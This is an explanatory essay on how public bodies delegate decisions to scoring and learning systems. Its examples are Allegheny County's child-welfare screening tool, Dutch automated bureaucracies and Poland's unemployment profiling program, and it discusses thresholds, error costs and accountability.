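# Delegation chains in algorithmic decision-making: how decisions pass from public institutions to machine-learning systems

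## What is a delegation chain, and how does a decision pass along it?

Delegation means giving another party a task, along with the authority to carry it out, while remaining answerable for the result. Modern government consists largely of it. Voters choose representatives, the representatives entrust most of the governing to a prime minister and cabinet, the cabinet divides the work among its ministers, and the ministers rely on civil servants. Strøm, Müller and Bergman (2003), in *Delegation and Accountability*, compared seventeen West European democracies stage by stage along this route. A series of delegations in which each party passes on part of what it received is a delegation chain. Since about the middle of the 2010s some public bodies have added a further link. They give part of the task to a learning system: software whose decision rule comes out of a training procedure run on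 past records. (Where people wrote the rule out themselves, the software is a rule-based system.)

A delegator hands a task down to a delegate, who sub-delegates if they pass it on again. Economists call these two parties the principal and the agent, but "agent" is confusing here because in computing it now usually means an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions. A system that only scores cases doesn't do this. It does the work of a risk assessor, a person or body that estimates how likely a harm is so that an authority can act on the estimate.

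### What delegation buys, and what it costs

People delegate because someone else knows more or has the time, or because there are too many cases. A legislature cannot look into each report of a neglected child, and neither can the head of a county department whose intake staff make more than 80 decisions a day about such reports.

The gap in knowledge that makes delegation useful also makes it risky. *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust* (Dowding and Taylor, 2024) gives the example of a car mechanic, who may not understand the type of engine, may spend the afternoon on social media, or may do unnecessary work. The customer cannot easily tell, because they lack the knowledge they hired the mechanic for. Closer monitoring helps only to a degree. The paper quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who wrote that "the principal can never hope completely to check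 the agent's performance". Even a skilled engineer depends on the mechanic to look under the hood, and a customer who supervised every step might as well do the repair.

Political scientists distinguish two problems with delegation. Adverse selection means picking the wrong delegate because ability is hard to judge beforehand, while moral hazard means slack or self-serving conduct afterwards, which is also hard to observe. Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, thought parliamentary government was better suited to handling adverse selection than moral hazard. A public body that adopts a machine-learning system faces a version of each problem, because it may pick a poor system, and a system that did well in trials may do badly in use.

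*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Who holds real authority depends on who has the information, and overload and urgency are among the factors that shift it to subordinates. A manager who signs forty recommendations in a morning has the right to refuse any of them, but may have little effective control over the decisions.

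### From judgment to learned rules

Child protection illustrates the change from human risk assessors to learned rules well because the older methods are still used alongside the new one. Until August 2016, call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has about 1.2 million people, used their own judgment to decide which reports of neglect to investigate. These screeners, the staff who take reports of mistreated children, could look up a family's history in the county's linked records. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that they had little guidance on how to use what they found, and that the county could not confirm that they had looked. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool that came next, which is a reason for caution where the study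 favors it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports that screeners in those years sent almost half of the lowest-risk cases to investigation and turned away one in four of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" here presumably means the score that the later model would have given.

Checklists are the usual remedy for such inconsistency. Pennsylvania's regulations include one, on which a county agency must rate each of a core set of factors, such as earlier abuse, drug and alcohol use by the adults and family violence, as no, low, moderate or high risk (Child Welfare Information Gateway, *The Use of Safety and Risk Assessment in Child Protection Cases*, 2021). The makers of an actuarial checklist choose its items and points by looking at which items went along with bad outcomes in past cases. About two thirds of US states have some version of Structured Decision Making, a family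 of checklists. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services lists several drawbacks: a checklist must be short enough for a busy worker to finish, many items are subjective, workers fill in checklists wrongly, and they are rarely tested on local families. The department bought an alternative, so it has a reason to criticize checklists, but its complaints are all plausible.

With a statistical score, people delegate the weighing of facts to a calculation. A regression uses past records to work out how much each fact should count, replacing the points that a committee could print on a card. It can include hundreds of facts, more than any worker would have time to enter. There is no sharp line between such a score and a learning system. In both, people supply the records and the method, and the calculation produces the rule.

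The gain in accuracy can be large. The department cites a California comparison between a predictive model and the Structured Decision Making tool. Of the children the model placed in its top 7 percent, 74.9 percent went into foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of an equally large group that the tool rated highest. Putnam-Hornstein also led this research.

### How a learning system gets its rule

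Allegheny's tool is a fairly typical example and is unusually well documented. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues describe how they built the tool's second version.

They needed past cases with known outcomes. They started with 82,211 records, each for one child in one report between April 2010 and July 2014, and kept the 45,801 in which the county had investigated. They attached 451 variables to each record, covering the allegations, facts about the family and the birth, and earlier contact with child welfare, jail, juvenile probation and mental health services. Race was not among the predictors.

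Next they chose a target label, the recorded outcome that the system learns to predict. They used whether a court ordered the child to be placed outside the home within two years. This is a proxy, a measurable substitute for the serious abuse and neglect that the county cares about.

Training is the search for a rule that gets from the variables to the label. The team set aside 13,577 records for checking and trained on the other 32,224. They tried several methods and settled on one called LASSO, in which the prediction depends on a weighted sum of the variables,

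$$b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_{451}x_{451},$$

and the computer looks for the weights $b$ that make

$$\text{prediction error}(b) + \lambda \sum_j |b_j|$$

as small as possible. The second term is a charge on weights. Because every weight costs something, the procedure keeps a variable only if it earns its place, and most weights end up at exactly zero. The number $\lambda$ sets how steep the charge is. The team tuned the model by cross-validation, which means fitting repeatedly on nine tenths of the training records and checking on the remaining tenth. Out of the 451 variables, 126 survived. People chose the candidates, the label, the method and the measure of success. Nobody chose the 126, and nobody wrote down how much each should count.

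The model's predictions are useful but far from perfect. Given a randomly chosen child whom a court later removed and another whom it did not, the model gives the removed child the higher score about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

To make a score, the team ranked the children by predicted probability of removal and divided them into twenty equal bands. A child who scores 20 is in the top 5 percent. The score is therefore a rank, not a probability, and a 20 means that removal is more likely than for nearly all the other children, but not necessarily that it is likely. The last part is a threshold, a score above which the county treats a case differently, which is 17 for Allegheny's highest-risk group.

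### One report, link by link

Suppose a teacher phones to report that a pupil keeps arriving hungry and in dirty clothes. Schools make about 13 percent of the county's neglect reports. The state has a single toll-free number for such calls, and every county must take reports around the clock, according to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Making and Screening Reports of Child Abuse and Neglect*.

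The authority to act on the call starts with the legislature. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Child Protective Services Law* (1990) makes the county agency the sole civil agency for receiving and assessing reports of children in need of protection. The agency must have enough qualified staff, follow a state-approved risk assessment process, and finish its assessment within 60 days. State staff sort the reports, and the county must investigate any allegation that fits the statutory definition of abuse. It can choose whether to investigate the rest, which mostly concern neglect and made up 85 percent of the referrals that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied. The legislature therefore gives the county wide discretion within a deadline. The county must notify the state whether the report was valid and whether it took the family on, but it doesn't have to report how it reached those decisions.

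The county then passed part of its discretion to outsiders. According to *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, an undated public page by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the department requested proposals in 2014, with a foundation's support, and gave the contract to a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. The department gave the team its records and asked a fairly open question about how it could use them to make better decisions, and the researchers supplied nearly everything needed to turn that question into a calculation.

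A client can check little of this, as one episode shows. Vaithianathan and colleagues reported that the first version of their model ranked pairs of cases correctly 77 to 78 percent of the time. They later noticed, and disclosed, that siblings could have appeared in both the training and test records, so they had partly tested the model on families it had already learned from. A county official reading the original figure would probably not have caught the error.

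The researchers then gave the training procedure records, a label and a measure of success, and it set the weights. The researchers can read the resulting rule, and they published the list of weighted variables, whereas nobody can usefully follow the calculation in the very large models that Dowding and Taylor discuss. But no one on the team judged how much each variable should matter. The weight on the time since a parent last used a mental health service, for example, reflects how that variable was associated with removal in the old records, after accounting for all the other variables.

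After the teacher calls, the screener takes down the details, checks the names against the county's records, reviews the family's history and runs the tool. The tool calculates a score for every child in the home but displays only the highest, without showing what it is based on. Screeners whom researchers interviewed in 2022 did not know which facts went into the score or how much each counted, and some reran the tool with slightly altered data to find out. The screener also considers who called, what exactly the teacher saw, and whether it suggests danger. The model does not use these details. Since its second version, it has included the type of allegation but not the conversation.

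A supervisor reviews the screener's recommendation and either approves or rejects it. Formally, the county makes its decision at this step. The supervisor adds a second opinion but understands the score no better than the screener did.

If the answer is yes, the case moves to an investigator in one of the regional offices, who visits the home, talks to relatives and teachers, and has 60 days to investigate. Neither the investigator nor any later caseworker is given the score. The county cut the chain here on purpose, which seems sensible because the score can then affect which families get a visit without influencing how the investigator sees them.

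At the far end of the chain, a judge may order the child's removal, and orders of that kind are the labels from which the model learned. The training data therefore included outcomes that screeners rarely saw. Before the tool arrived, screeners almost never found out what happened to the families they had sent on or turned away, which Rittenhouse and colleagues remark left them little opportunity to improve. Access to these outcomes is a good part of the case for learning systems, but also a good part of the worry about them, because the recorded "outcome" is itself a decision by the same child protection system.

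### Advice, defaults and decisions

People make decisions in this chain mainly at two points. The county and its researchers make choices when they build the system, and these apply to every later family. The system then computes its results without human involvement. Screeners and supervisors review those results and decide one family's case at a time.

The value of the review depends heavily on what happens if the reviewer does nothing. If a system advises, nothing happens until a person decides. If it sets a default, its output takes effect unless a person steps in. If it decides, its output takes effect and nobody can reverse it case by case. Dowding and Taylor give the common labels for these arrangements as humans "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop".

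Allegheny's tool both advises and sets defaults. In the 2019 design, 72 percent of reports fell in a range where the screener sees a number on a colored bar but no recommendation. Such scores may not influence people much. In the transcripts analyzed in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026), caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores and disregarded middling ones.

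As the department described it in 2024, when a report scores 18 to 20 and there is a child under 16 in the home, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software presets the decision to "investigate". A supervisor can override this but must do so explicitly and justify it in writing. In the 2019 design, about 24 percent of all reports met these criteria, although only 15 percent of children were in the top three bands, presumably because each report takes the score of its highest-scoring child. An opposite but weaker default now applies to reports that score 1 to 12 and in which every child is at least seven. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that a screener can choose to investigate a low-risk report without a supervisor's approval.

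The statute, not the software, contains a rule that decides what happens to a report. Every report that meets the definition of abuse goes to investigation. The tool scores those reports too, but the score does not affect that decision.

Staff can refuse a default, but it still influences their decisions. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff accepted the preset investigation 61 percent of the time between December 2016 and November 2018. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool raised investigation rates mainly among the highest scores, and the department's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) likewise traces a rise to children under the high-risk protocol. Neither finding quite isolates the effect of the default, because the screen that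 presets the decision also explicitly labels the family high-risk, and a screener might respond to the label alone.

The supervisor keeps the right to decide, but refusing the preset requires a written argument, while accepting it takes no effort, and the office has dozens of other calls to get through. Aghion and Tirole identify overload and urgency as conditions that shift real authority, meaning effective control over decisions, away from the person with the formal right to decide. Some of the real authority over high-scoring families has probably passed through the score to whoever chose the label and the threshold.

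### Can a model be a delegate?

A skeptic will say that a model is no more a delegate than a thermometer is. The theory of delegation developed around delegates with interests of their own, such as a mechanic who wants more money or less work, and a weighted sum has no interests. On this view, the county uses the model as an instrument, the researchers and screeners are the only delegates, and talk of the model's "authority" just helps people avoid responsibility.

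Part of this is plainly right, and people who speak of delegation concede it. Dowding and Taylor say that algorithms have no interests or preferences in the human sense. In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) define automated decision-making as delegation from a human to an information-processing system, and insist that some human always controls the automation and remains responsible for it.

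The delegator's problem is a gap between what it wants and what the delegate does, when it cannot easily see that gap. This problem can arise whatever the delegate's motives, and even if it has none. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, go through each of the theory's six standard assumptions and replace self-interest, which is hard to apply to machines. A system with no intentions can still depart from its delegator's goals because of biased training data, a mistake in how its builders specified the model, or a badly defined objective.

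Allegheny's tool is an example of bad specification. Its first version contained two models and showed the screener the higher score. One model predicted whether a child the county had turned away would be the subject of another report within two years. Another report can mean that the county missed a danger, but it can also have other causes, such as a custody dispute, and Vaithianathan and colleagues concluded that high scores could reflect those causes. The model also tended to overrepresent Black children, because reporting is the step with the greatest racial disparity. Hospital injury records suggested that it added nothing to the other model, which predicted removal from the home, and the team dropped it. For two years, the county had a delegate that could send investigators to the wrong families, though no one had intended this.

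The data can also change while the model stays the same. The definitions of behavioral health diagnoses changed between the first version and the second, so the categories in the old research records no longer matched those in the daily data, and the team had to remove most of those variables. A human assessor would probably have noticed that the forms looked different, but a fitted model keeps applying the same weights.

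Dowding and Taylor keep the word "opportunism" for this kind of divergence but warn that they intend no moral judgment. The word seems a poor choice because it invites the misreading the skeptic complains of. They also make the useful point that some divergence does have a motive, when a designer builds a system to favor commercial interests over the user's. The motive then belongs to the designer, and the ordinary theory of delegation applies to the designer unchanged.

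The skeptic's argument does apply to remedies. Human delegates stay roughly in line because they care about their pay and reputation and fear dismissal. These incentives have no effect on a model. Officials can only inspect it, test it, correct its data, change its objective or stop using it, and Wuttke and colleagues expect problems with most of these measures. Officials may be unable to understand how the system reaches its results. Once the human experts have left, the office may be unable to take the task back. The people affected may find no clear way to challenge a result.

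The Allegheny tool differs from a thermometer in two ways. A thermometer's makers decide what it measures and how, but the county's researchers left the content of the rule to a training procedure. A thermometer's reading also has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas a high-risk score opens an investigation unless somebody objects. The tool therefore acts as a delegate, because it fills in what the delegator left open and its output takes effect. Where the tool only displays a middling score that a screener may ignore, "instrument" describes it about as well, and the choice of word matters little.

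The effect of delegation on answerability matters more, since a model cannot be answerable for a decision. Loi and Spielkamp call delegation ideal when every task the system performs serves the human's goal as the human intended. The human then stays fully responsible, in fact as well as in name. They think this rarely happens. Their example is a personnel officer in a public agency who ranks applicants with rating software. She was poorly trained on it, her managers encourage its use for everything, and she has no time to read the applications properly. When an applicant asks why he lost the job, she truthfully explains that the software looked like the fairest and most accurate way to rank people in the hours she had. It was unsuited to that post, but she had no means of knowing. Her answer doesn't help the applicant, because her managers made the choices that mattered and he has no right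 to question them.

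## What do people decide while the system is being built?

Before the personnel officer opened her rating software, somebody had decided what counts as a good applicant, which records to use and how much each fact should matter. The builders of any scoring system choose the question, the data, the target label and the inputs. They also decide, often without noticing, how bad each kind of mistake is, what score should prompt action, and when to retrain the system. *From Pre-labeling to Production* (2025), a study of machine learning in the public sector, calls such engineering decisions "rarely neutral" because they can affect both how accurate the predictions are and what an auditor can later check. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021) argue in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* that if officials have not settled a policy question before the modeling starts, the modelers settle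 it when they choose what to predict.

### The question and the data

Poverty and homelessness are hard to define precisely, so officials tend to choose a part of the problem that they can measure, which may not be the part that people were arguing about. Levy and colleagues cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who observed that Americans used to ask what people owe one another under conditions of inequality. Once cities and states ran their poverty programs with algorithms, the question became how to match need to resources and keep out the ineligible.

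Even a narrow goal such as "prevent hardship" can be interpreted in different ways. Suppose a city has money to help households through a sudden loss of income. It could try to save as many as possible from ruin or protect whichever household is in the most danger. Abebe and colleagues, whose work Levy and colleagues review, found that small changes in how this problem is defined can completely reverse the order in which households get help. The city could also use a rule that doesn't predict anything. Lee and colleagues built a rule for distributing donated food by combining the preferences of the people involved, so there is no true answer to check its decisions against.

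A public body mostly has records on the people it already deals with. Allegheny County, for example, has records from Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), but none of therapy that a family pays for privately. Better collection could in principle fill that gap, but it would not help where the records are accurate and describe a past that nobody wants to repeat. Levy and colleagues regard using historical data as itself a policy choice, because it shows at least a willingness to reproduce some of that past.

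People also decide whether to link records. In Pasco County, Florida, the school board and the state's child welfare department had each collected data on students to support their education and health. The sheriff's office combined these data with its own files to list the students it thought most likely to "fall into a life of crime".

### What to predict, and from what

Santa Clara County, California, has a tool that ranks homeless people for permanent housing. It uses records from seven county agencies to predict who will be among the costliest users of public services in the next year. There is a decent case for predicting cost, since it may go along with need and housing one very expensive person may free up money for others, but a young person who costs little now may cost and suffer more over a lifetime. Kube and colleagues, working on a similar problem, instead predicted whether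 a person would return to the shelter system. The California tool's creators called it "a fair, objective tool for triage", but Levy and colleagues point out that it can be objective only after somebody has decided what it should predict.

Builders tend to prefer labels that are easy to measure, and these often describe the agency's own work. When analysts from RAND, an American research organization, modeled fire station closures in New York, they used response time instead of deaths and property damage, which were fairly rare and depended on much that the fire department could not control. They gave lieutenants stopwatches to record response times. This made the model workable, but it then relied on the assumption that arriving quickly means fighting fires well, and on honest reporting by firefighters who did not want to cooperate.

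People also have to decide what to use the predicted label for. *AI Mismatches* (2025) distinguishes what a system infers from the task it supports. Allegheny's tool infers the chance of foster care placement, while the worker's task is to decide how much attention a case deserves now. Someone had to judge that estimating that chance would help the worker make that decision.

Builders can choose inputs by testing every variable and keeping those that improve accuracy, but accuracy alone doesn't settle which ones to use. A fact that predicts the outcome well, such as having sought help for depression, may be one that a legislature would not want to count against people. Other predictive facts may disadvantage a racial group even though race itself is not an input. Builders also tend to use what agencies record, which is mostly people's problems. Levy and colleagues describe a concern about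 "deficit-based" models, which contain many signs of high risk and few signs of low risk, such as a grandmother living next door.

### The price of each mistake

A county that acts on risk estimates can make two kinds of mistake about a family. It can investigate when nothing is wrong (a false positive) or stay away when a child is in danger (a false negative). Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a needless intervention, $C_{FN}$ the cost of a missed case, and $p$ the probability of harm. Intervening is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Holding back is a mistake with probability $p$, so its expected cost is $p\,C_{FN}$. It makes sense to intervene when

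$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}.$$

Adding $p\,C_{FP}$ to both sides gives $C_{FP} < p\,(C_{FP}+C_{FN})$, and therefore

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

The rule comes from the computer scientist Charles Elkan, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives it in this form. The derivation assigns no cost to correct decisions. A justified visit takes staff time too, but *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) notes that a table of costs can be rewritten so that correct decisions cost nothing, without changing any choice.

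If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, as in the example in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), the threshold falls to 25 percent. It is 20 percent if a miss is four times as bad, and 10 percent if a miss is nine times as bad.

These differences change the outcome of real cases. Suppose two officials use the same model and agree on all the facts, including that a hundred families each have a 15 percent risk. Investigating every family means about 85 needless visits, and investigating none means missing about 15 children who needed help. If one official thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a needless visit, the 15 misses are as bad as 135 needless visits, so she investigates. If her colleague thinks a miss is only four times as bad, the misses are as bad as 60 needless visits, so he does not. *First-See-Then-Design*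 (2026) makes the general point that even if a model is perfectly calibrated, so that 15 percent of the cases it rates at 15 percent do turn out badly, the best decision still depends on the decision-maker's values.

An office that acts at a threshold $t$ treats a miss as $(1-t)/t$ times as bad as a needless intervention, whether or not anyone has thought about that ratio. At a threshold of 5 percent, the ratio is 19 to one. A modeler who looks for the rule that classifies the most cases correctly has set it at one to one, probably without consulting anybody.

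A budget can also set the threshold. Suppose a county gets 1,000 reports a month and has the staff to investigate 200. The threshold is then the risk of the 200th riskiest family. If that risk is 30 percent, the county is acting as if a miss were about 2.3 times as bad as a needless visit. Hiring more investigators would raise that ratio, though the finance office wouldn't describe the decision that way.

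It also matters whose costs are counted. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) uses two tables of costs, one that assigns a cost to both kinds of mistake and another that assigns no cost to rejections. The second table suits lenders and employers, who never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan or done the job well, but it leaves out what the applicant loses.

Allegheny County chooses which neglect reports to investigate, so setting the ratio was up to the county. Instead, it has a cut-off in a ranking, at a score of 18. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes the guidelines that strongly encourage staff to investigate the highest-scoring reports. An office can adopt guidelines like these without stating how much a needless visit harms a family. An outsider cannot work out the ratio from the cut-off alone, because the threshold rule needs calibrated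 probabilities and not scores that only rank people, as *To do or not to do* (2021) points out. Someone would have to look up how often courts remove children who score 18, and then judge how closely removal corresponds to serious harm.

### When to train again

A programmer can edit a rule-based system on the day a new law takes effect, but a learning system has no line of code that states the rule. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that some legal scholars warn against using learning systems in government for this reason. The builders have to wait for cases decided under the new law to train on. In Allegheny, the first complete records arrive two years after any change, because the label covers the two years after a report.

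A model that is retrained too rarely keeps applying old policy. But retraining also changes policy, because the new weights move some families above the threshold and others below it even though the statute hasn't changed. Someone has to decide how large a shift needs approval and who must approve it.

### Turning law into code

The statute is the only part of the chain that elected representatives wrote. Where a system applies a statute directly, its builders must put the text into a form a computer can follow. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how this happened in two Dutch agencies.

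Officials who awarded student grants once had enormous freedom in their decisions, and most of them knew their students. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. In the mid-1960s the agency brought in computers to store files and print decisions. To automate one step, the agency had to standardize the steps before it, and by the early 1980s the officials did little more than press a button to accept what the computer proposed. In 1986 a new act set out the whole assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials.

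Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each consider the circumstances. Under the system introduced that year, a camera photographs the license plate and a computer generates a fine of a fixed amount. A driver who could prove that a traffic sign was missing used to have a chance of a lower fine, but the new law does not allow this.

Bovens and Zouridis call the result a system-level bureaucracy, in contrast to a "street-level" one, in which officials meet the people they decide about. Much of this is an improvement in their view, since software isn't influenced by details such as whether an applicant came by car. But they argue that discretion, the room for judgment that a law leaves open, has moved to the system designers, legal policy staff and computer experts, whom they call system-level bureaucrats. These people must decide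 what a vague term means and which databases to connect. For example, the designers of the student grant system built in one reading of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected that reading.

Some laws have an "if this, then that" form, which programmers can turn into a decision tree fairly directly. Others only name the interests that an official must weigh. Bovens and Zouridis thought that these goal-oriented laws would be much harder to automate, but Poland automated one.

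### The Polish job centers

From 2014 to 2019, every Polish job center used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three groups. The program was rule-based, meaning that people wrote all of its questions and point scores and it learned nothing from data. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that it had "little, if nothing" in common with machine learning, although an article by Kuziemski and Misuraca had mistaken it for artificial intelligence. It belongs here because its builders' documents became public and show people making policy at nearly every step.

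Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur reconstructed what happened from those papers and from interviews with twelve participants. When the Ministry of Labour and Social Policy started work in June 2012, more than two million Poles were unemployed. In the previous year, fewer than 13 percent of the unemployed had received active help, such as training or a subsidized job. The law's priority groups covered around 90 percent of the unemployed, so in practice local staff chose whom to help. The ministry could not give those staff orders, because the job centers had belonged to local government since 2000, but it could propose legislation and develop the centers' software.

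The statute that followed created three "profiles of assistance". Profile I, for people who supposedly needed little help, mostly offered job placement. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of programs. People in profile III lost access to nearly all the regular programs, though they kept their free health insurance and no longer had to look for work. The statute's only rule for assigning people to profiles was that the help be "appropriate" to their needs. A ministerial regulation listed fifteen factors, among them "readiness to adapt to labour market requirements", but did not specify how much each should count.

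The program specified what the law had left out. It answered eight of its 24 questions from the registration file, and a caseworker answered the other sixteen during an interview, choosing from fixed lists. Each answer carried 0 to 8 points, and more points meant that a person was supposedly less employable. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska print many of the scores. A person's main reason for registering added 0 points if it was help finding work, 2 if it was unemployment benefit, 4 if it was health insurance, and 8 if it was a pre-retirement benefit. Being a woman added one point. Out of a possible 155 points, a total above 22 put a person in profile II, and a total above 59 put them in profile III.

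Some of these scores conflicted with the law. The regulation referred to a person's "reasons" for registering, but the program accepted only one. Another question asked what people would do to improve their chances of finding work, and the ministry's handbook treated every answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" as a good sign. Those answers included working without a contract, although the Labor Code requires a written one.

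Neither parliament nor the public knew how the ministry had arrived at the formula. The ministry had tuned it on pilot data to put 20 percent of people in profile I, 60 percent in profile II and 20 percent in profile III. An internal report justified this split by "practical, economic and strategic considerations". Nobody had measured how many people needed each kind of help. In 2015, well after the legislative process had ended, the ministry quietly changed the target to 15–70–15. It estimated that the change would affect more than a tenth of the unemployed, a group of hundreds of thousands of people.

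The formula seems to have missed both targets badly. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, cites official statistics in which only 2 to 5 percent of people were in profile I and around 30 percent were in profile III. Perhaps the pilot group was unrepresentative. Caseworkers also sometimes adjusted the answers they entered to get the result they wanted.

The team also designed the program before Parliament passed the law it was meant to carry out. It had a first version, with scores, by the end of January 2013, tested a draft in 24 job centers between July and September, and had the final questionnaire in December. The ministry published its draft of the regulation, with the fifteen factors, on December 30, 2013. Parliament passed the statute in March 2014, and the minister issued the regulation in May. "We did some things a bit in the dark," one of the builders told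 the researchers, because the outlines of the law were secret even from the team. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur conclude that the program probably shaped the legal criteria, not the other way round.

Caseworkers had the final say on each profile but had to justify any change. Over the life of the system, they corrected fewer than 4 percent of profiles. In the first half-year, they accepted 99.4 percent. The ministry took this as evidence that the program worked, according to *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Do algorithms mislead?") by Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021). This was weak evidence, and the ministry had reason to know it, because its own documents noted that staff avoided making corrections.

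The ministry refused to disclose the scores, arguing that people would cheat. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, took it to court and won in 2016. Two years later the Constitutional Tribunal, in *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed K 53/16* (2018), unanimously struck down the provision that had let the minister, rather than parliament, specify the data used for profiling. It gave parliament twelve months to act. It also held that the constitution did not require a separate appeal against a profile. The ruling therefore concerned who may authorize the use of personal data, and a statute listing the same fifteen factors might well have satisfied it. In a passage that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur quote, the judges did notice a deeper problem, which was that the questionnaire did not simply repeat the regulation's factors but specified them, "and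 therefore modifies them".

The government withdrew profiling in 2019. Flaszyńska (2020) attributes the decision mainly to the ruling and to an evaluation in the job centers. AlgorithmWatch reports that 44 percent of the centers found profiling useless in their daily work.

### Who gains power?

In Poland, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that senior officials at the ministry and its labor market department made most of the important decisions, with selected job-center staff in a lesser role. Under the theory of system-level bureaucracy, the technical staff should have gained the most. The officials and job-center staff wrote the questions and argued over the scores in meetings. A statistician joined later, with the narrow task of making the questionnaire more reliable and producing the 20–60–20 split. The ministry got a way to ration scarce help without announcing it, and some influence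 over local offices that it could not command. Some of the people who built the program openly saw it as a way around a law they disliked and had no hope of changing.

This is good evidence against the idea that code always shifts power to the people who write it, but it is a single case, and an unusually favorable one for the ministry. The ministry built the system in-house, apparently to save money, and any civil servant can argue about a table of points. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes a different situation at the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, where a small group of developers works in a separate building and suggests new applications and improvements. Management decides which to adopt, but in practice the developers steer much of the software's development, despite having no formal authority. The paper also attributes wide discretion to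 data analysts, because they look for the patterns that determine which tax returns an official will check.

The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Zouridis and colleagues accept that ministers and top managers keep the formal power to approve or refuse whatever the engineers propose. The dispute is over who has real authority, which probably depends on who understands the proposal well enough to change it. In Poland, the officials had that understanding.

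Ministry officials would understand less of a learning system, so specialists would probably gain influence, but the ministry would keep some control. Its most powerful tool was the 20–60–20 split, which it could have imposed just as easily on a learned model's scores without knowing how the model produced them.

### When nobody writes the weights

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found the discrepancies in the Polish program by checking whether each question, answer and score had a basis in the statute or the regulation. If one had no basis in either, somebody had added it, and they could try to find out who and why. A court could run the same check, much as the Dutch court did with travel expenses.

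The method does not work on a learned rule. Suppose training gives a weight of 0.4 to a parent's recent use of a mental health service. A lawyer can ask whether the county may use that fact at all, but it makes no sense to ask whether 0.4 is a correct reading of the statute, because nobody intended it as one. If the builders dropped a related variable, the weight might become 0.6. Publishing all the weights doesn't change this. A lawyer can still compare the statute with the choices people made about the label, the permitted inputs, how much each kind of mistake counts, and the threshold. People can also test the results, for instance by checking whether the system treats similar families alike.

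Rule-based systems can also be hard to inspect. In the two Dutch agencies that Zouridis and colleagues studied, which handle child benefit and income tax, the rules were "virtually untraceable" even for the agencies' own computer experts, because programmers had been adding to the software for years. The Polish rules were short and clear, but outsiders needed a leak and a lawsuit to see them.

Learned rules also have the advantage that their errors can be measured. Most countries that profile the unemployed predict something observable, such as whether a person will still be out of work after a certain time, so they can check how often the prediction is wrong. The Polish program used a statistical method from psychological testing to try to measure a hidden quality, "employment potential", rather than predict an outcome. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues point out that this method assumes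 the hidden quality causes the answers, the way mathematical ability causes correct solutions on a test. Applied to the job centers' questions, it implied that a person's employment potential determines their age, sex and place of residence. Nobody tested whether the scores measured anything, so for five years no one could say how many people the program had put in the wrong profile.

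## How much does a public body know about a system it buys?

Officials at the Polish ministry could argue over every question and score in their program because they had written it. Most public bodies buy their systems instead. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees who handle technology purchases or oversight in seven US cities. Five of those cities could not develop AI themselves. The paper cites a 2023 statement by Senator Gary Peters that commercial vendors supplied more than half of the AI tools that federal agencies used. The share is probably higher in local government, which has fewer people able to build such tools.

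When an agency buys a system, a company chooses the label the model is trained to predict, the data it uses and how heavily each kind of mistake counts. The agency is still accountable for those choices, but it may not know what they were.

### The routes of purchase

A system gets the most scrutiny if a city buys it by tender. The city publishes a request for proposals, vendors send in detailed bids, and a panel of staff scores them. In one city, ten evaluators scored each bid from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan, then met to pick three vendors for a live demonstration. Lawyers negotiate a contract, which may settle who pays if somebody sues the city for bias, and in some cities the council must approve it.

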